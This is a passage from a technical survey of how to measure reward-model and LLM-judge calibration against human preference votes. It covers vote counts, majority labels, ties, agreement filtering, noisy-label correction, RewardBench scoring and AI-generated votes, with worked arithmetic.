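For Qwen, the Brier reward gave the best result on both measures. For Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, but the Brier-trained model had the lowest squared error. The two rankings can differ because only squared error includes the variation in p* among comparisons with similar predictions.

But the two measures also had different targets. Li and colleagues computed the ECE against the majority of the ten votes and left out ties, so a judge that reproduced the vote shares perfectly would have had a substantial ECE. The ECE gap of 0.005 between the two Gemma versions is also small for a test of this size. The squared error is therefore better evidence of which version is closer to the voters. Noise from using only ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the Brier-trained Gemma's squared error, so its pointwise error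 is between about 0.051 and 0.076.

Gemini-2.5-Flash simulated the voters by playing seven personas, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concise answers. One of them, an "everyday user", had four times the weight of each of the others. The table therefore shows how well the judges matched this artificial population.

Tests on human labels were narrower. One used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with three human votes each. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Agreement doesn't test the probabilities, although three votes per comparison would have been enough to estimate pointwise error. Another test used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. People preferred Gemma 1.0 to its successor 43% of the time. The best fine-tuned version of Qwen predicted 37%, while the worst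 untuned baseline predicted 74%. This test puts all the predictions in a single bin, so errors on different prompts can cancel.

### More comparisons or more votes each

For training, the results favour more comparisons over more votes on each. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward on single votes beat fine-tuning on ten-vote shares for both models, but the two approaches differed in method as well as data. Li and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. This version beat the untuned model but did worse than the one trained on 50,000 single votes. The second test is better evidence, though it used one model and simulated voters, and the larger set may also have allowed more training steps.

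For testing, the best choice depends on the quantity the tester wants. Suppose the budget is N votes, with m on each comparison. The vote frequency in a group with the same prediction then has variance

[m Var(p*) + E[p*(1 − p*)]] / N.

For a fixed total number of votes, the variance of a group's vote frequency grows with m, the number of votes per comparison, whenever the true preference probability p* varies within the group. This is because extra votes on one comparison give no information about the others. One vote per comparison is therefore best for measuring calibration.

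Pointwise error requires at least two. Write d for p* − f and w for p*(1 − p*). The average product over all pairs of votes on each comparison then has variance

[m Var(d²) + 4E(d²w) + 2E(w²)/(m − 1)] / N.

The first term rises with m because the test covers fewer comparisons, and the last falls because each comparison's error can be estimated more precisely. The next table applies both formulas to 10,000 votes and a model that always predicts 0.7. p* is 0.7 for half of the comparisons, 0.95 for a quarter and 0.45 for a quarter, so the true pointwise error is 0.031.

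| Votes per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error of vote frequency | Standard error of pointwise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0046 | Not estimable |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0031 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0058 | 0.0021 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0070 | 0.0019 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0132 | 0.0026 |

Collecting two votes per comparison instead of one makes the vote frequency only 7% less precise and makes pointwise error measurable. Beyond five votes, the estimate of pointwise error hardly improves, and by 50 it is getting worse. The best number depends on how much the model's errors vary between comparisons, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open the general trade-off between more labels and more cases. For a test set meant to measure both quantities, two to five votes per comparison is a reasonable choice.

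## How vote collection and label processing change the target

A vote frequency estimates the preferences of the people who voted, as altered by any processing of their votes. More votes reduce chance error but can't correct a wrong target. Suppose 70% of a population prefers the first answer, but processing raises its share of the labels to 78%. A million labels would estimate the 78% precisely, and a model that correctly predicts 70% would still look miscalibrated.

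### Majority labels

Reducing several votes to one majority label causes a shift of this size. If p* = 0.7 and three judges vote independently, the first answer wins when all three or exactly two of them choose it:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

With five judges, it wins with five, four or three votes:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837.

Suppose a model predicts 0.7 and is perfectly calibrated to individual votes. Measured against majority labels, it looks underconfident by 0.084 with three judges and by 0.137 with five. Dropping tied comparisons increases the shift. With four judges, breaking 2–2 ties at random gives a target of 0.784, the same as with three judges, but dropping them gives 0.886. With ten judges and ties dropped, as in the ECE of Li and colleagues, the target is 0.947.

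A tester can't undo the shift by running the formula backwards, because it depends on how p* varies among comparisons with the same prediction. The model predicts 0.7 in all three of these populations:

| Preference probabilities | Individual votes | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.736 | 0.746 |
| 70% equal to 1, 30% equal to 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

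Majority labels also change the models trained on them. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies a simple case in which all judges follow the same logistic curve. A model fitted to majority labels learns the right ranking, but its scores are too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of judges. If each judge prefers a response with probability 0.7, the matching gap in a reward model is 0.85 for single votes, 1.29 for the majority of three judges, and 1.64 for the majority of five.

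Cheng and colleagues compared training on every label with training on majority labels, using 108 photographs of two similar bird species with 39 labels each. The model trained on every label was more accurate and had a lower calibration error. On CIFAR-10H the two approaches differed little, because annotators agreed unanimously on more than 80% of the images. Using every label did better when the researchers kept only the 441 images with at most 90% agreement. However, they also found that if the assumed curve is wrong, adding annotators keeps improving the ranking learned from majority labels but stops helping a model trained on every label.

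Reward models show a similar rise in confidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley–Terry models on the MultiPref dataset. On comparisons where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, average confidence was 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on every vote. The difference was smaller on HelpSteer2, 0.75 against 0.72. These figures don't show which training method brought confidence closer to the vote shares.

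### Ties

Many voting sites let people declare a tie, and there is no neutral way to turn a tie into a yes-or-no vote. Suppose 50% of voters choose the first answer, 20% choose the second and 30% call it a tie. The first answer's share is 0.71 if the tester drops ties and 0.65 if each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so a model can be calibrated to only one of these numbers.

Ties are common enough for this to matter. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 30% to 40% of votes were draws in each of three Chatbot Arena datasets. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", which leaves 64.3% in favor of one of the answers.

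Dropping ties also changes the mix of queries in the test set. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap in overall strength between the two chatbots had almost no effect on how likely a tie was. Easy factual questions therefore make up a smaller share of a test set without ties than of the queries people ask.

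Dropping ties can shift the vote frequency in a bin. Suppose half of a bin's comparisons get a decisive vote 90% of the time, and 80% of those votes favor the first answer. The other half get a decisive vote 50% of the time, and 60% of those votes favor the first answer. Weighting all comparisons equally gives a frequency of 0.70, but pooling the decisive votes gives 0.73, because comparisons with fewer ties contribute more of those votes.

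The target may also change over time. "Both are bad" votes became more common during the period that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* covers. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the interface, the paper attributes the remaining increase to judges' rising standards. If that is right, old and new votes on similar answers don't estimate the same preferences.

### Filtering for agreement

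Some dataset makers collect several judgments and discard those that disagree. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected ratings from up to five annotators for each answer and kept the three that agreed most. NVIDIA's contractor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The final dataset omits about half of all annotations.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) uses a similar rule for direct comparisons, which annotators scored from −3 to 3. It dropped a comparison if the three closest scores spanned more than two points. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail this test because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. The rule removed 10% of the comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to a larger collection and kept over 40,000 comparisons. It released those whose scores averaged zero but did not train reward models on them.

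With yes-or-no votes, keeping the three most similar votes out of five would remove all visible disagreement. At least three of five judges always agree, so every comparison would end up with a 3–0 result. If p* = 0.7, the first answer would win 83.7% of comparisons, exactly as with a majority label. Graded scores can still differ after filtering, so the effect on the HelpSteer datasets is weaker but in the same direction.

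High agreement in a filtered dataset is therefore weak evidence that people agree. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They attribute this to filtering, strict recruitment and quality control. Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.39 from the unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations. The annotation tasks also differed, so filtering explains only part of the gap.

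Removing whole comparisons distorts the remaining votes too. Suppose five judges vote on each comparison, p* is always 0.7, and the makers keep only comparisons on which at least four judges agree. About 56% of comparisons remain, and 83% of their votes favour the first answer, because the filter removes every 3–2 split. The tester can avoid this distortion by using some votes to select comparisons and others to measure calibration. The result then describes only the less disputed comparisons, but the votes used to measure calibration are an unbiased sample for each one.

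A filter that removes genuine disagreements makes people look more unanimous than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that the discarded votes are usually not mistakes. By their definition, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. In the samples they read, the length of the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, respectively, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. In one case, annotators disagreed about whether a question on gold and silver necklaces deserved an answer of 356 words or 53.

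### Who votes

Removing annotators who often disagree with the others changes the population. If seven people in ten always prefer detailed answers and three always prefer short ones, the three will agree least with the other annotators. Removing them raises the vote frequency for detailed answers from 0.7 to 1.

Recruitment and training can have similar effects. Wang and colleagues used one contractor for general, scientific and coding prompts and another for prompts in languages other than English. Annotators at the first mostly called one answer "better", while scores at the second clustered around a slight preference either way. The researchers suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The instructions also required annotators of code to consider whether it contained enough comments, so their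 votes partly reflect a rule that an ordinary user might not apply.

If the dataset records which group each voter belongs to, the tester can reweight the votes. Suppose an answer has 70% support among adults and 50% among teenagers, and adults cast 80% of the votes but make up 40% of the target population. The raw vote frequency is 0.66, but the target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. Giving each adult's vote a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each teenager's a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 corrects this. The weighting reduces precision, so an estimate from 1,000 votes is only about as precise as one from 500 equally weighted votes. The method fails if the teenagers who voted are unlike other teenagers.

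Even a representative pool of voters gives probabilities only for the population as a whole. In *PEBS*, Raj writes that pooling people who use rating scales differently produces "a single average rater who is nobody in particular". On PRISM, adjusting a reward model's scores separately for each person reduced the error in predicting that person's other ratings by 8.58%. A developer who wants to predict individual users' choices needs a target specific to each user.

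### Mistaken votes

In some tasks, each case has a right answer, but the recorded labels are sometimes wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows how to measure calibration against the right answers without seeing them.

Let A be the label an annotator records. The annotator records 1 with probability a when the right answer is 0, and with probability b when it is 1. Here c(f) is the share of cases with prediction f whose right answer is 1. These cases contribute b × c(f) to the average label and the others contribute a × (1 − c(f)), so

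E[A | f] = a + (b − a)c(f).

With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.9, the average label is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 would look overconfident by 0.08, no matter how many cases the tester collected.

The correction solves the equation for c(f). Each label A becomes

(A − a) / (b − a),

which is 1.125 for a recorded 1 and −0.125 for a recorded 0. Their average is 0.82 × 1.125 − 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.9, as it should be. The tester then computes the ECE as usual, with corrected labels in place of votes. The corrected labels are noisier, so in this example the tester needs about 2.6 times as many cases to estimate c as precisely as with error-free labels.

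Taking a majority vote reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If three annotators with these error rates make independent mistakes, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time and the average label is 0.878.

#### Finding the error rates

The correction requires a and b, which a tester rarely knows. Hanada and Futami estimate them from the pattern of agreement between annotators. One annotator's labels are not enough, because many recorded 1s could mean that 1 is often the right answer or that the annotator often records 1 by mistake.

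Three annotators can produce eight label patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are two error rates for each annotator and the overall share of cases whose right answer is 1. With two annotators, there are only three numbers for five unknowns. Splitting the cases into those with high and low predictions gives six numbers for six unknowns, which is enough if the true share of 1s differs between the two groups.

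The tester also has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong, because swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 throughout would fit the labels equally well. The annotators' mistakes must also be independent once the right answer is fixed, and their error rates must not depend on the model's prediction. These last two assumptions are harder to accept, because both fail if some cases are hard for everyone, including the model.

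#### Experiments

In simulations with three annotators and 8,000 cases, the corrected estimate was off by 0.013 on average for a perfectly calibrated model. For two models with true errors of 0.090 and 0.083, it was off by about 0.004. Majority labels did nearly as well for one of these two models, because two of three careful annotators are seldom wrong on the same case.

Label errors did more damage when Hanada and Futami used the noisy labels for recalibration. They simulated two to four annotators on four real datasets, on topics such as income and credit. The models' ECE against the original labels averaged 0.080. Replacing predictions with the average noisy label in each bin raised it to 0.101, while using corrected labels lowered it to 0.014. But on one dataset, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised the ECE from 0.107 to 0.121.

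Another experiment used real human labelling mistakes from CIFAR-10N, where three people labelled each image. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and the original CIFAR-10 labels were treated as correct.

| Predictions | ECE against original labels | ECE against average human label | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 0.0213 | 0.0283 | 0.0244 |
| Recalibrated to human labels | 0.0435 | 0.0045 | 0.0470 |
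| Recalibrated to corrected labels | 0.0047 | 0.0429 | 0.0048 |

Each recalibrated version is very well calibrated by one standard and poorly calibrated by the other. The corrected estimate stayed close to the error measured against the original labels, but nobody checked whether its assumptions held for these images.

### Mistake or difference of opinion?

The question of whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle has a right answer. Hanada and Futami state that their method assumes there is a right answer and so treats disagreement as imperfect measurement. If people disagree because they have different preferences, the same correction introduces an error.

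Votes alone may not show whether the minority has different tastes or is mistaken. Suppose every comparison splits the population 70/30, and half of the splits favour the first answer. Three independent votes on each comparison then have exactly the same distribution as three labels from annotators who are wrong 30% of the time. The method would estimate a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, and convert a vote frequency of 0.7 into (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1. If the minority has different tastes, a model that predicts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, and majority labels distort the target. If the minority is mistaken, the same model is underconfident by 0.3, and majority labels improve the target.

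Telling whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or taste takes other evidence, such as the reasons they give or a check by an expert. In the example about the South African president, an annotator who chose "Jacob Zuma" because they believed it was true made a mistake, but one who knew it was out of date and still preferred a short answer to a hedged one did not. The findings of Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences of taste are more common in general chatbot data, so the vote share is usually the better target there. Questions in arithmetic or medical diagnosis usually have a right answer, so a 70/30 split among annotators is a reason to look for it.

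Whether to keep mistaken votes also depends on the model's purpose. A developer who wants to predict user satisfaction should keep them, because a user fooled by a wrong answer is still satisfied, but a developer who wants a chatbot to be correct should not train it to match those votes.

### Benchmarks with constructed labels

Some benchmarks avoid votes by building comparisons in which one answer is known to be better. *RewardBench* (2024) states that a good reward model will choose a verified better answer 100% of the time, which in effect sets every preference probability to 0 or 1.

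Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the reward model four answers to each prompt, of which one is correct, so guessing scores 25%. They preferred this to agreement with people's choices because such choices are subjective. How they established the correct answer depends on the category:

| Category | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate |
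| Precise instructions | A program checked a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | Majority voting, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | Written rubrics applied with GPT-4o, then a manual check |
| Focus | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |

A sixth category, Ties, has several equally correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". Thies and colleagues left it out when they measured calibration on this benchmark. For the other five, they converted the four rewards into probabilities that each answer is the best, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

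probability of answer i = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

Their printed formula divides the rewards without exponentiating them. This would not match how Bradley–Terry models define a reward and could give negative probabilities, so r in the formula presumably stands for the exponentiated reward. They then pooled the probabilities for all four answers and computed the ECE with ten equal-width bins, using the share of correct answers in place of the vote frequency.

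This top-1 ECE is on a different scale from the ECE for pairs. For example, a model might always assign 0.7 to its top answer and 0.1 to each of the other three, with the top answer always correct. The gap is 0.3 for the top answers, which are a quarter of the rows, and 0.1 for the rest, so the top-1 ECE is 0.15. Comparing the top answer's confidence with its accuracy would give 0.3.

Calibration was most closely related to accuracy in the Focus and Safety categories. Part of the relationship between calibration and accuracy may be arithmetic. If two overconfident models average 0.85 confidence but are right 80% and 65% of the time, the gaps between their confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.20. The more accurate model is better calibrated here without being better at estimating its own uncertainty.

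A low ECE on such a benchmark means that the model's probabilities match how often it identifies the labelled answer, which can differ from the share of people who prefer that answer. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a fluent answer with a subtle error to a correct but dull one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 matches the readers exactly but counts as wrong on the benchmark. Even where most readers prefer the labelled answer, a model that matches their share looks underconfident, as it does against majority labels. The ECE values in *RewardUQ* have the same limitation, since they come from RewardBench.

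Measured calibration error also depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the comparisons. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because RewardBench 2 has four options instead of two. Harder wrong answers lower accuracy, and the same model will then look more overconfident unless its confidence falls by the same amount.

### Votes from AI models

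When an AI model supplies the votes, p* becomes the chance that this AI, with its particular prompt and settings, picks the first answer. Collecting more votes estimates that chance better. If the AI always gives the same verdict on a comparison, its vote share is 0 or 1 even where people are evenly divided. Li and colleagues obtained varied votes by assigning personas, but the choice of personas then determines the shares. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models playing specialists match real specialists' preferences.

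AI judges can also have systematic preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. GPT-4 also determined which answer counted as correct for some of RewardBench's difficult chat prompts, which helps reward models trained on its preferences. Such a model can look well calibrated because it has learned the judge's biases.

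Asking the same AI several times won't reveal these habits. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict on 20% of factual comparisons and never changes its verdict on any comparison when asked again. Its three votes on each comparison would always agree, so Hanada and Futami's method would estimate an error rate of zero. Using different AI models as annotators is more useful, but they may still make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data.

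Human votes on a random subset of the comparisons can reveal the difference. In each bin, the tester subtracts the average AI vote on the subset from the average human vote, and adds the result to the average AI vote on the full set. This corrects the target, but it reduces the number of human votes needed only if the AI can identify which comparisons people find one-sided. If people split 70/30 on every comparison in a bin, the AI's vote does not help predict the next person's vote, and the tester needs as many human votes as before.
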